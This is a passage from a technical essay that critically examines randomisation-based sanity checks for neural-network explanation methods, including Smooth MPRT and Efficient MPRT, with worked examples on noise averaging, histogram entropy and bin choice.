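A single random draw can also be unrepresentative. In one of Zafar and colleagues' sixteen combinations, RoBERTa on film reviews, the SHAP overlap between the trained and untrained classifiers was 85%, compared with 14 to 45% in the other fifteen. That untrained classifier almost never changed its prediction, whichever tokens they removed. Repeating the test with several random seeds would show whether such a result comes from the explanation method or from one unusual network.

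### Object detectors

An object detector predicts a class for each object and the coordinates of a box around it, and an explanation can be computed for either. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, on three detectors trained on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. They randomised the weights from the last layers backwards.

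Besides using SSIM, Padmanabhan and colleagues scored the maps by eye on six features, such as whether the texture changed and whether the random network's map still looked like an edge drawing. EfficientDet-D0 scored 7 with all four explanation methods and SSD scored 5. Faster R-CNN scored 5 with the two forms of integrated gradients but only 1 with the two forms of guided backpropagation. They conclude that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the explanation method.

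Details of the architectures support part of this claim. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLU units, so guided backpropagation has no negative signals to remove there and becomes the ordinary gradient. Its good score on this model is therefore a score for the ordinary gradient. Randomising Faster R-CNN produced a checkerboard pattern in its explanation maps. The pattern shifted across the image, but its repeated texture kept SSIM high, so part of the apparent insensitivity came from an artefact of the network.

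The study covers only 15 images, too few to rank detectors. Its scoring is subjective and deducts a point if a random network highlights only the object of interest, which Cao and Wu's results suggest a random convolutional network may do legitimately. The reported outcomes are also inconsistent. In the results section, every method passes the weight test, but according to the conclusion, only EfficientDet-D0 passes both the weight and label tests.

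### Comparing explanations with the input

A single similarity score cannot separate what two maps share because of the input from what they share for other reasons. The October 2026 paper *GNN-VIEW* adds comparisons that help to do this. It randomises all the weights of its graph-based weather model at once, with five different seeds, and compares four kinds of pairs:

| Pair | What a high similarity would indicate |
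|---|---|
| Trained explanation and random explanation | Training made little difference to the explanation |
| Two random explanations from different seeds | The input, the architecture or the method fixes much of the explanation |
| Trained explanation and input | The explanation may largely copy the input |
| Random explanation and input | The input reaches the explanation without any learning |

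The paper compares the detailed maps with Pearson rather than Spearman correlation because most inputs are too far from the predicted location to affect the prediction. Their near-zero scores would raise the Spearman correlation, much as black pixels did on MNIST. Kendall correlation, another measure of agreement between rankings, compares how explanations rank whole input fields, such as temperature at one height and time.

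For two forecasts during Hurricane Laura, one of temperature and one of rainfall, the trained model's integrated gradients were always less similar to those of random models than the random models' were to each other. This held for both the maps and the rankings. Training had therefore moved the explanations away from a pattern that random models share. Results for the paper's random and high-error targets agreed, and gradient times input was about as sensitive.

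The input comparisons help to interpret that shared pattern. If the trained map has correlation $a$ with the input, the random map has correlation $b$ with it, and the maps have nothing else in common, their correlation with each other will be $ab$. With $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.7$, a correlation of 0.56 between the maps would reflect the input alone. If $a$ and $b$ were both near zero, the same correlation would need another cause, such as a skip connection or the limited area from which the model can draw information. *GNN-VIEW* does not make this calculation, but its comparisons provide the correlations needed for it.

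In the hurricane case, the maps had almost no correlation with the input, so they were not simply copies of it. The rankings did resemble a ranking of the fields by the size of their values. This could be because large values influence the forecast more, which would be harmless, or because the ranking reflects size alone. The paper's test between these explanations was to remove each of the 166 fields in turn and measure how far the forecast moved. The integrated-gradients ranking predicted these changes better than the size of the fields did.

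An explanation can copy the input's edges and still have a low correlation with the raw input. For example, if the left half of an image is white and the right half is black, an edge map that marks the boundary equally on both sides has zero correlation with the image. Comparing the explanation with the output of an edge detector would detect this copying. Neither comparison would resolve Yona and Greenfeld's objection, because a map that marks the whole object may be correct for both networks.

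### Language models and sparse autoencoders

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) apply a random baseline to a different kind of interpretation, which uses sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry, called a latent, corresponds to a recognisable concept.

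Heap and colleagues trained separate autoencoders on layers of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using 100 million tokens of text each time. The dictionary had 64 times as many latents as the activations had dimensions, and 32 latents could be active at once. They compared five versions of each language model:

- the trained model;
- a model with all its weights redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
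- the same, but with the trained token embeddings left in place;
- the model as it was before training began;
- a control, which was the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding.

Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 latents from each autoencoder, using examples of text that activated each latent. It then judged whether the tokens marked in a passage fitted the description. The score is the probability that a correctly marked passage ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

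In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed close to 0.5. In the smallest, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one. An earlier study of one-layer transformers also found that such scores separated trained from random models, so the overlap doesn't occur in every model. The method of randomisation mattered again, as the versions that preserved the scale of the trained weights scored closer to the trained model on standard measures of autoencoder quality than the version from before training did.

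Random models can score well because a latent that responds to a single word is easy to describe. In a model from before training, one latent responded to "trainers" and another to "papers". Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens with the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t ,$$

where $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of the latent's total activation in the examples that activate it most. A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In the randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. The largest trained model also had latents with both high entropy and good descriptions, which Heap and colleagues interpret as more complex concepts.

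Heap and colleagues train a new autoencoder for each model and compare average quality scores without matching individual latents. Unlike MPRT, this experiment does not measure whether the map of a given input changes. Two autoencoders could contain completely different latents and still get the same average, so equal scores do not mean that the interpretations are insensitive to the weights. The entropy results suggest that the latents did differ, even though the score used to evaluate them did not separate trained from random models.

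Zafar and colleagues found something similar for text explanations. When tokens were removed from film-review sentences in the order given by SHAP, an untrained BERT classifier changed its prediction after losing 26% of them on average, compared with 49% for a random order. A faithful method should find the tokens that drive even an untrained classifier, although Zafar and colleagues count this result against the explanation methods. A good fidelity score therefore shows that an explanation fits its model, whether or not the model has learned anything.

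## What does averaging over noisy inputs correct?

Hedström and colleagues designed Smooth MPRT to remove the advantage that noisy explanation methods have in the original test. Like the original, it scores the similarity of two maps, but it first averages each map over many noisy copies of the input, which largely cancels random variation. They introduced the test in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, a 2023 workshop paper, and added it to Quantus, an open-source library of metrics for explanations.

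Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) introduced this averaging in *SmoothGrad*. They proposed that gradient maps look noisy because the slope of the class score fluctuates sharply over tiny distances. They altered an image in steps so small that the first and last versions looked identical. The network classified every version correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed substantially between versions. If the proposal is right, averaging the gradient over nearby inputs should be more informative than taking it at one point. They presented this explanation as a conjecture and allowed that the scattered pixels might instead be central to the network's decision.

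### Averaging before comparing

One round of Smooth MPRT has four steps.

1. Draw $N$ arrays of random noise $\eta_i$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and add each to the input to get the copies $x_i = x + \eta_i$.
2. Explain every copy under the trained model $f$ for the class $y$, and average the $N$ maps.
3. Explain the same copies under the randomised model $\hat{f}_l$ for the same class, and average those maps.
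4. Compare the two averages:

$$q = \rho\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Phi(x_i, f, y),\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Phi(x_i, \hat{f}_l, y)\right).$$

Hedström and colleagues define the test with bottom-up randomisation, but the averaging works with any layer order. They also treat $N = 1$ as the original MPRT. (Strictly, the formula with $N = 1$ explains one noisy copy, and it matches the original test only if $\sigma$ is zero.)

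The averaging has to come before the comparison. Comparing the maps copy by copy and then averaging the $N$ similarity scores would give a less variable result, but it would still be too low, because the noise in each pair of maps would still lower its score.

### How much noise the average removes

The earlier invented example had a signal correlation of $r = 0.6$, signal variance $s$ and noise variance $n$. If the noise is also independent from copy to copy and the signal is the same in all of them, averaging divides the noise variance by $N$, and the correlation becomes

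$$r' = \frac{r}{1 + \dfrac{n}{Ns}} .$$

| Copies $N$ | As much noise as signal | Nine times as much noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| 50 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| 300 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

When there is as much noise as signal, averaging over 50 copies restores almost all of the correlation. This also corrects the ranking in that example, because the noisy method now scores 0.59 and no longer beats the clean method, which scores 0.40 (lower is better).

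Real maps can break both assumptions. Nearby inputs activate many of the same ReLU units, so their gradients share some of their noise. If the noise in any two copies has a correlation of 0.2, its variance after averaging is $n(0.2 + 0.8/N)$. The score for equal noise and signal is then 0.49 at 50 copies and cannot exceed 0.50, however many copies are averaged. If $\sigma$ is so small that every copy activates the same units, all the gradients are identical and averaging changes nothing.

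A larger $\sigma$ makes the copies more independent, but it also changes the signal. Take the function

$$f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x_1} + 0.05\,x_2$$

at $x_1 = 1$. Its gradient is $(0.034, 0.05)$, so the second feature ranks first. Averaging the gradient over normal noise with $\sigma = 0.2$ multiplies the first slope by $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ and leaves the second alone, which gives $(0.056, 0.05)$. The ranking has reversed, although the original gradient contained no noise. In general, the average converges to the gradient of a smoothed version of the function, and more copies only bring it closer to that.

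Noise can also push pixels outside the range of valid values. A black pixel is at the bottom of the range, so half of its noisy copies fall below it. On MNIST, whose images are mostly black, about 40% of the pixel values in each noisy copy would be invalid. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise remaining in SmoothGrad maps to such samples, and puts its proportion as high as 12.6%. Drawing more copies does not help, because the same share of pixel values falls out of range.

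The trained and randomised networks may also need different amounts of averaging. Suppose that noise equals signal in the trained network's map but is 50 times as strong in the random network's map, which is conceivable given how badly gradients shatter in random networks. A single copy then scores 0.06, and 50 copies raise this only to

$$\frac{0.6}{\sqrt{(1 + 1/50)(1 + 50/50)}} \approx 0.42 .$$

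Averaging does not correct the score of a method whose output contains no signal. A method that returns pure Gaussian noise keeps its near-perfect score for any $N$, because two averages of independent zero-mean noise are still unrelated and normalisation restores their scale.

If the noise is never negative, SSIM can rise without any shared signal. Averaging maps of uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 brings the result closer to a flat map at 0.5, and two flat maps have a high SSIM. With each map divided by its root mean square and $C_2 = 0.0009$, the SSIM between two independent noise maps is about 0.002 without averaging, 0.06 when each is an average of 50 copies, and 0.29 when each is an average of 300. A higher score under Smooth MPRT is some evidence that noise had lowered the original score, but it does not prove that averaging has recovered a common signal.

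### The ImageNet experiments

Hedström and colleagues ran Smooth MPRT on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 with the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. They applied seven explanation methods and randomised the layers from the input upwards. They divided each map by its root mean square and measured similarity with SSIM. They tried 1, 20, 50 and 300 noisy copies of each image, and summarised each curve by the area under it.

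Averaging explanations over 50 noisy copies of each input raised SSIM strongly for gradient-based methods, including the absolute gradient and SmoothGrad, but barely changed it for guided backpropagation and the LRP variant that uses only positive contributions. This pattern would be expected if noise had made the gradient methods look better than they should in the original test. It also suggests that this kind of noise had little effect on the other two methods' scores.

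SmoothGrad's score rose strongly even though SmoothGrad had already averaged 20 noisy copies before the test added its own averaging. If noise and signal were equally strong in a single gradient map, those 20 copies would already have brought the score in the example to 0.57, leaving almost no room for it to rise. The strong increase fits better with noise several times as strong as the signal. However, the added noise may also have changed the signal, as in the two-feature function above, and the experiment does not separate these causes.

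Averaging over noisy inputs only slightly reduced the differences between methods. The largest SSIM gap between any two methods during randomisation fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 (roughly 11%) and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18 (roughly 8%). Hedström and colleagues see the narrowing as support for Binder and colleagues' argument that the similarity measures favour noisy gradient methods. The change is in the direction that argument predicts, but the kind of noise that averaging removes seems to explain only a small part of the largest gap.

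The largest gap is a crude summary, however, because it depends on only two methods at one point of the curve. If three methods scored 0.10, 0.15 and 0.48 before averaging and 0.14, 0.35 and 0.48 afterwards, the largest gap would fall by only 0.04, from 0.38 to 0.34, even though the middle method's score rose by 0.20. In their discussion, Hedström and colleagues describe the margins between methods as small. That is hard to reconcile with gaps of 0.34 and 0.46 on an index with a maximum of 1, unless they mean the margins at the end of randomisation.

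The area under the curves changed steeply up to 50 copies, especially for the gradient methods, and then flattened, with slight variations even at 300, so Hedström and colleagues recommend 50. Smilkov and colleagues, judging by eye, had also seen little change in their maps above 50 samples. But the right number depends on how noisy the method is. In the table above, going from 50 to 300 copies adds only 0.01 when noise equals signal, but 0.07 when there is nine times as much noise. The experiment also had no setting between 50 and 300, so it shows only roughly where the flattening begins.

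Fifty samples can be too few for a single heat map to settle. In *SAM The Sensitivity of Attribution Methods to Hyperparameters* (Bansal, 2020), the SmoothGrad map for a photograph of a match stick, classified by a ResNet-50, kept getting smoother as the number of samples rose from 50 to 200 and then to 800. A similarity score averaged over 1,000 images can level off sooner than any single map.

### The noise setting

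Smilkov and colleagues define the noise level as $\sigma/(x_{\max} - x_{\min})$, the standard deviation of the noise as a share of the range of input values. They found by eye that levels of 10 to 20% gave the best balance between a sharp map and the structure of the original image, though the ideal level varied from image to image. At 20%, the standard deviation is

$$\sigma = 0.2\,(x_{\max} - x_{\min}).$$

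Hedström and colleagues write that they follow this heuristic, but they print the standard deviation as $0.2/(x_{\max} - x_{\min})$. The printed formula makes the noise smaller as the range widens, when it should make it larger. The two formulas differ by a factor equal to the square of the range, so they agree only if the range is 1.

| Input values | $\sigma$ under SmoothGrad's convention | $\sigma$ as printed |
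|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| −2.1 to 2.6, common for ImageNet networks | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 0 to 255 | 51 | 0.0008 |

The formula probably gives the definition of the noise level by mistake, where it should give the standard deviation. Their description of SmoothGrad uses the same form, with 0.1 instead of 0.2. The results do not show which standard deviation they used. Large noise would explain the strong rise for gradient methods, but small noise might explain it too, because the derivatives in Smilkov and colleagues' illustration fluctuated even under noise with a standard deviation of 0.01.

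The experiments used the Quantus implementation, so its code determines the noise in the published curves, even if the formula differs. Anyone who repeats the experiments should take $\sigma$ from the code and report it as a share of the input range, so that readers can tell whether the noisy photographs were slightly grainy or heavily degraded.

Hedström and colleagues compared several values of $N$ but report only one noise level, $\sigma$. Increasing $N$ makes the estimate of the average for a given $\sigma$ more precise, but it cannot show whether that $\sigma$ was a good choice. Their diagram of the problem shows noise pushing the measured score below a "true score". That true score has no unique value in practice, because a different $\sigma$ would make the curves settle at a different height.

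### Which explanation does the score describe?

Smooth MPRT can be written as the original test applied to a different explanation method. Define the smoothed method as

$$\bar{\Phi}(x, f, y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Phi(x + \eta_i, f, y).$$

The Smooth MPRT score is then

$$q = \rho\big(\bar{\Phi}(x, f, y),\; \bar{\Phi}(x, \hat{f}_l, y)\big),$$

which is the original MPRT score for $\bar{\Phi}$. If $\Phi$ is the gradient, $\bar{\Phi}$ is SmoothGrad. Smilkov and colleagues also smoothed integrated gradients and guided backpropagation in this way, and Captum's *NoiseTunnel*, a tool in a software library for PyTorch models, does it for any attribution method the user supplies. Running the original test on a method wrapped in that tool gives the same score as Smooth MPRT, provided that both use the same noise and process the maps in the same order.

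The result depends on whether absolute values are taken before or after averaging. Two slopes of 0.5 and −0.5 average to zero, but their absolute values average to 0.5, so taking absolute values first preserves noise that would otherwise cancel. Hedström and colleagues used absolute values for the absolute gradient and SmoothGrad, but did not state whether they took them before or after the test's averaging.

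This equivalence limits what the score can show. If a developer's software displays the plain gradient, the developer sees a noisy map, but Smooth MPRT evaluates a smoothed map that is never displayed. A high similarity score would then describe SmoothGrad and might not hold for the plain gradient. If the software displays smoothed maps, the original test on those maps already gives the relevant answer. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that noisiness is arguably a property of the explanation method, and that removing it before evaluation may give biased or unrepresentative results.

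Hedström and colleagues also list a related difficulty with methods that already smooth their maps. With 20 samples at a noise level of 10% inside SmoothGrad, and assuming 50 copies at 20% in the test, each SmoothGrad map in the test averages 1,000 gradients at a combined noise level of about 22%, because the variances add. The test also turns the plain gradient into SmoothGrad with 50 copies at 20%, so comparing the two methods becomes a comparison of two SmoothGrad settings, apart from the treatment of signs. The same problem affects NoiseGrad, which averages explanations over random changes to the weights.

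Smooth MPRT is more useful as a check alongside the original test than as a replacement for it. If a method scores 0.06 without averaging and 0.51 with it, the low original score was probably due to noise, and a ranking based on it would be unreliable. If both scores are low, averaging gives no evidence that noise was the reason. It would then help to run the method again on the unchanged network with fresh noise, because the two averages should agree closely. If they don't, averaging over 50 copies has left too much noise to interpret either score.

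### Cost and new settings

Averaging over $N$ noisy copies of each input multiplies the number of explanations the test computes by $N$. VGG-16 has 16 layers with weights, so the original test computes 17 explanations per image, one for the trained network and one after each of 16 randomisation steps. With 50 copies this becomes 850, and with 300 copies 5,100. For 1,000 images and one explanation method, the recommended setting of 50 copies requires 850,000 explanations instead of 17,000.

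Some methods need many gradient calculations for a single explanation. Hedström and colleagues computed integrated gradients in 20 steps, each of which needs its own gradient, so Smooth MPRT with 50 copies takes about 17,000 gradient calculations per image. Going from 50 to 300 copies multiplies the computation by six but reduces the typical size of independent noise by a factor of only about 2.4, the square root of six. A researcher who needs only the yes/no answer can skip the intermediate layers and compare the trained network with the fully random one, which takes 100 explanations per image.

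The test also adds two settings, $\sigma$ and $N$, to the existing choices of layer order, scaling and similarity measure. Hedström and colleagues warn that suitable values may not exist for some kinds of data, such as climate data. A photograph with some grain is still plausible, but independent noise at every point of a temperature map breaks the smooth transitions between neighbouring places, and a model trained on real weather may respond in ways that have little to do with the forecast being explained. Gaussian noise cannot be added to words, so for a text classifier the experimenter would have to add it to the embeddings, where a noisy copy may no longer correspond to any word.

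## Can a rise in complexity replace the similarity score?

Smooth MPRT still scores the similarity of two maps, so a method that returns pure noise keeps its near-perfect result. Efficient MPRT, the other modified test by Hedström and colleagues, measures the complexity of each map separately instead of comparing the two pixel by pixel. Its score is the rise in complexity once every layer of the network has been randomised.

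### Definition

Let $e$ be the explanation from the trained network and $\hat{e}$ the explanation for the same input and class after full randomisation. The score is the relative change in complexity,

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)} .$$

A positive score means the explanation became more complex, and zero means its complexity did not change. The lowest possible score is −1, which occurs when the second map has no complexity. Higher scores count as better, unlike in the original test, where lower scores do.

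The function $\xi$ can be any measure of complexity. Hedström and colleagues use histogram entropy, which sorts the scores in a map into $B$ bins and measures how evenly they fill the bins:

$$\xi(e) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \ln p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j},$$

where $c_i$ is the number of scores in bin $i$. The entropy is zero if one bin holds every score, and it reaches its maximum, $\ln B$, if all bins hold the same number. The base of the logarithm makes no difference to $q$, because it cancels in the ratio.

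Take a map of 100 pixels and four bins, ordered from the lowest scores to the highest.

| Map | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 | Bin 4 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 90 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.415 |
| Random network | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 1.280 |

The first entropy is $-(0.90 \ln 0.90 + 0.06 \ln 0.06 + 0.03 \ln 0.03 + 0.01 \ln 0.01) = 0.415$. The trained network's map sets a few pixels apart from a uniform background, while the random network's map spreads its scores over the whole range. The test result is

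$$q = \frac{1.280 - 0.415}{0.415} \approx 2.08,$$

so complexity has roughly tripled.

Hedström and colleagues prefer the histogram to the usual entropy measure of complexity, which treats each pixel's share of the total absolute score as a probability and so discards the signs. They also say the histogram normalises the map implicitly. This holds if the bins run from the map's lowest score to its highest, because multiplying every score by the same positive number then leaves the bin counts unchanged.

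### An expectation about random networks

A trained classifier usually gives most of the probability to one class, while a fully random one tends to spread it over many, so its output has higher entropy. Hedström and colleagues therefore expect a faithful explanation of the random network to carry less information, and their test takes higher complexity as the sign of that. This is plausible, but they do not derive it, and the link between an uncertain output and a complex map fails in some simple cases.

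A linear classifier can become almost completely undecided without its explanation becoming more complex. Suppose that two classes differ by 4 in score, which gives the favoured class a probability of 0.98. Multiplying all the weights by 0.01 shrinks the difference to 0.04 and the probability to 0.51. The gradient map also shrinks by a factor of 100, but its histogram is unchanged, so the complexity score is zero even though the gradient describes the model exactly both before and after the change.

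Whether randomisation raises the output entropy depends on how the experimenter draws the new weights. If the weights produce ten class scores that differ by about 0.1, each class gets a probability near 10% and the entropy is high. If the weights have a larger spread and one score exceeds the others by 10, that class gets almost all of the probability and the entropy is low.

*Playing the network backward* (2026) reports a real case in which an explanation became simpler. It ran the cascading test on 565 ImageNet photographs with several explanation methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP. These two methods divide an image into patches of similar pixels, hide different combinations of patches and estimate from the network's responses how much each patch matters. On a fully randomised ResNet-50, hiding patches no longer changed the output, so both returned constant maps.

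A constant map is the correct explanation of a network that ignores which patches are visible. All the map's scores fall into one bin, so its histogram entropy is zero, and Efficient MPRT would give it −1, the worst possible result. Constant maps are also a problem for a similarity score, because correlation with them is undefined. The paper sets the similarity to 0 by convention, which counts as a complete change.

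The result for a constant map also depends on the choice of $\xi$. If every pixel has the same score above zero, the usual entropy measure gives the map the highest possible complexity, because every pixel has an equal share of the total, while histogram entropy gives it the lowest. The definition of Efficient MPRT permits both measures, so the same explanation could get the best or the worst result.

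### The benchmark

Hedström and colleagues compared ten explanation methods in four settings. Two used LeNet, a small convolutional network, trained on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST to accuracies of 98.14% and 87.44%. The other two used VGG-16 and ResNet-18 with pretrained ImageNet weights. The team drew 1,000 random test images from MNIST, 1,000 from Fashion MNIST and 300 from ImageNet, and sorted the scores in each explanation map into 100 bins.

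The ten methods were the gradient, the absolute gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP, SmoothGrad, GradCAM, guided backpropagation and two forms of LRP, one with the small stabilising constant (LRP-ε) and one with only positive contributions. The control was an eleventh "method" that drew each pixel's score at random between 0 and 1.

No explanation method ranked first in all four settings. The rankings also differed considerably from those of the original MPRT. For example, guided backpropagation moved above the gradient-based methods. This disagreement alone does not show which test is right, but the random control is more informative because a sound test should rank it last. The control ranked lower under Efficient MPRT than under the original test in every setting, but in some settings LRP-ε, GradCAM or SmoothGrad ranked below it by small margins.

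The control's lower rank follows almost directly from the definitions. Two independent maps of noise get the best result in the original test, but their histograms are almost the same, so their complexity score is near zero. For images the size of MNIST digits, with 784 pixels in 100 bins, the two entropies are about 4.54 each and typically differ by about 0.01, which puts the score within about 0.003 of zero.

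A method that ranks below this control must therefore have a score close to zero or negative, so its maps barely gained complexity, or became simpler, when the network was fully randomised. This may happen with GradCAM because it sets negative values to zero, and a random network gives many of its grids negative class weights. If the random network's map has more zeros than the trained network's map, more of its pixels share a single bin, which can lower its entropy. The benchmark does not test this explanation.

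### Does any method reach the ideal?

Hedström and colleagues also plot histogram entropy as they randomise the layers from the input upwards. They compare the curves with a theoretical limit of complete randomness, which they say would indicate perfect faithfulness, and with the entropy of the network's own output probabilities. No explanation method reached the limit or reproduced the path of the output entropy. They conclude that all ten methods perform poorly in absolute terms.

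That conclusion sets too high a standard for explanations. With 100 bins, the maximum entropy is $\ln 100 = 4.61$, which requires scores spread evenly over the whole range. In a linear model with 50,000 inputs and weights drawn from a normal distribution, the gradient map is the list of weights, so the map is perfectly faithful to a completely random model. But most of the weights lie near zero, while the largest and smallest lie about 4.2 standard deviations away. Sorting them into 100 equal-width bins gives an entropy of about 3.90, well below the maximum.

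Output entropy is also an awkward reference, because its maximum depends on the number of classes. It measures how evenly a network spreads probability over them. In base 2, which Hedström and colleagues use for output entropy, the maximum is 3.32 for the ten classes of MNIST and 9.97 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Histogram entropy with 100 bins has a maximum of 6.64 in the same base, whatever the number of classes. An ImageNet explanation therefore could not match the output entropy of a network that gives every class equal probability. Hedström and colleagues suggest another reason for the mismatch, a "complexity gap" between a network with a vast number of parameters and an explanation with far fewer dimensions. If so, failing to follow the curve is a limit of every heat map and is weak evidence about whether one method is more faithful than another.

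The benchmark more firmly supports the weaker claim that all ten methods' explanations change to some degree when the weights are randomised. Hedström and colleagues therefore count all ten methods as passing the yes/no check.

### Changes that a histogram misses

The formula alone shows several things that the test cannot detect. The analysis below applies the formula to invented maps and is not experimental evidence.

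A histogram records how often each score occurs but not where. Suppose a trained network recognises an espresso in the left half of a picture, and a random network responds to a baboon of the same size in the right half. If the method marks both objects equally strongly, the two histograms are identical and the complexity score is zero, even though the explanation has moved from one object to the other, a change a developer would want to see.

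For the same reason, the measure cannot distinguish a shape from random speckle. A map that gives 1 to a bird covering half the image and 0 to the sky has an entropy of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Scattering the same ones and zeros at random over the image removes any recognisable structure but leaves the entropy at 0.69. Hedström and colleagues describe the random network's explanation as less informative, but a loss of spatial order doesn't change the entropy unless the distribution of scores changes too.

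Reversing the sign of every score also leaves the result at zero, because it mirrors the histogram without changing its entropy. In the MNIST experiments on integrated gradients, changes of sign made up a large part of the difference between trained and random networks. Efficient MPRT keeps the signs, as its designers say, in that it puts positive and negative scores into different bins. But if the scores are spread smoothly and symmetrically around zero, taking absolute values halves the range and doubles the density of scores within it, so the entropy stays the same.

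| Change in the map after full randomisation | Correlation with the original map | Efficient MPRT score |
|---|---|---|
| None (edge detector) | 1 | 0 |
| New independent noise | About 0 | About 0 |
| Same scores at unrelated pixels | About 0 | 0 |
| Every score reversed | −1 | 0 |
| All scores become equal | Undefined | −1 |

The first two rows show the main improvement over the original test, since both methods are useless and neither now gets a good score. However, the explanations in the third and fourth rows also score zero, although they depend strongly on the weights. A score near zero therefore does not show that a method ignores the weights.

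A high score can be just as misleading. A method could measure how certain the network is and then light up pixels at random, 1% of them for a confident network and half for an uncertain one. The entropy of its map would rise from 0.056 to 0.69, giving a score of about 11, but the map would contain no information about which pixels influenced the prediction.

Measures that compare pixel locations can catch some changes that the histogram misses. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) presents a method that searches for a mask of pixels sufficient to preserve a network's output. The masks can look like the output of an edge detector, so the paper reports a test in which they were recomputed for 100 ImageNet images after randomising all the weights. The Pearson correlation between the original and recomputed masks was 0.278. The regions above a threshold of 0.5 had an intersection over union of 0.042,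 meaning that the pixels in both regions made up about 4% of the pixels in either. Two unrelated regions that each covered 8% of the image would overlap that much by chance. If the original and recomputed regions covered equal areas, their histograms of selected and unselected pixels would be identical, and complexity would not change.

No single similarity measure is safe either. Cosine similarity, for example, is high for any two smooth maps without negative scores. Two unrelated maps whose scores vary by 20% around their mean already reach 0.96. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which takes the same view of cosine similarity, tests explanations of a vision transformer for medical images, including a map that the model produces as part of its own prediction. After full randomisation, this map still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, which on its own would look like a clear failure. The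 paper's other measures show that the high scores had changed location. The correlation between the rankings of the map's patches had become negative, and the top 10% of patches in the two maps overlapped by 0.109, where chance would give 0.10.

### Room to rise

Dividing by the complexity of the original map is supposed to make scores comparable between methods. Hedström and colleagues consider this the most important feature of the test, because it takes into account how complex a method's maps are to begin with. But it also gives each map a different maximum score. Complexity cannot exceed $\ln B$, so

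$$q \le \frac{\ln B}{\xi(e)} - 1 .$$

In the four-bin example, the trained network's map starts at 0.415 and could score up to 2.34. Another method whose map starts at 1.280 could score at most 0.083, even if it responded fully to the weights. The second method might rank below the first only because its map started higher.

With 100 bins, a gradient map that resembles normal noise starts at a complexity of about 3.90 and can score at most 0.18, while a sparse map that starts at 1.0 can score up to 3.6. The original test gave noisy maps an advantage, and this version may give one to sparse maps. Sparseness can be useful to a reader, but it differs from sensitivity to the weights. Differences in starting complexity could explain part of the change in rankings between the two tests, although the benchmark doesn't separate them from the rise.

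Object size has a similar effect, which Hedström and colleagues acknowledge as a source of variation between tasks. Suppose a method gives 1 to the object and 0 elsewhere, and the random network's map always has an entropy of 3.90.

| Share of image covered by object | Entropy before | Rise in entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.199 | 3.70 | 18.6 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 3.21 | 4.6 |

The two rises are similar, but the score for the small object is four times as high, so it would account for most of the average over both images. The same method could therefore look more faithful on a data set of distant birds than on one of close-ups. This matters for satellite images, where a class such as forest can cover nearly the whole image, as *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) points out.

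On MNIST, the black background that distorted rank correlation also limits complexity. The black pixels, roughly 80% of the image, always share a bin in the maps of methods that multiply by the input. Even if all the remaining scores spread evenly over the other 99 bins, the entropy would be only

$$-0.8 \ln 0.8 - 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{99} \approx 1.42,$$

compared with 4.61 for a map without this restriction. Gradient times input and integrated gradients thus have much less room for complexity to rise than the plain gradient can have, for reasons that have nothing to do with the weights.

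When a map from the trained network is constant, its entropy is zero and the score is undefined. When the map is nearly constant, the denominator is close to zero, so a small change in entropy produces a very large score. Reporting $\xi(e)$ and $\xi(\hat{e})$ alongside their ratio would let readers see when this happens.

### Bins and extreme pixels

The number of bins is a free choice. Hedström and colleagues chose 100 because it gave robust results in experiments across their tasks and methods. Standard statistical rules for choosing the number from the data gave inconsistent results, which they attribute to assumptions, such as normality, that do not hold for all explanation methods. PnPXAI, another software library for evaluating explanations, also offers a histogram-based complexity measure, with a default of 10 bins.

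Changing from 10 bins to 100 can reverse a ranking. If the scores in each of the 10 bins spread evenly over the narrower bins, the entropy of both maps increases by $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. The rise stays the same but is now divided by a larger number. If half the pixels in a map score exactly zero, they stay in one bin, and the entropy grows by only half as much. Let method P have smooth maps and method Q have maps in which half the pixels are zero.

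| Method and bins | Entropy before | Entropy after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, 10 bins | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.60 |
| Q, 10 bins | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| P, 100 bins | 3.30 | 3.90 | 0.18 |
| Q, 100 bins | 2.15 | 2.65 | 0.23 |

P ranks above Q with 10 bins and below it with 100, although the maps are the same. Scores from studies that use different numbers of bins are therefore not comparable, and a ranking is more trustworthy if it stays the same when the number of bins changes from, say, 50 to 200.

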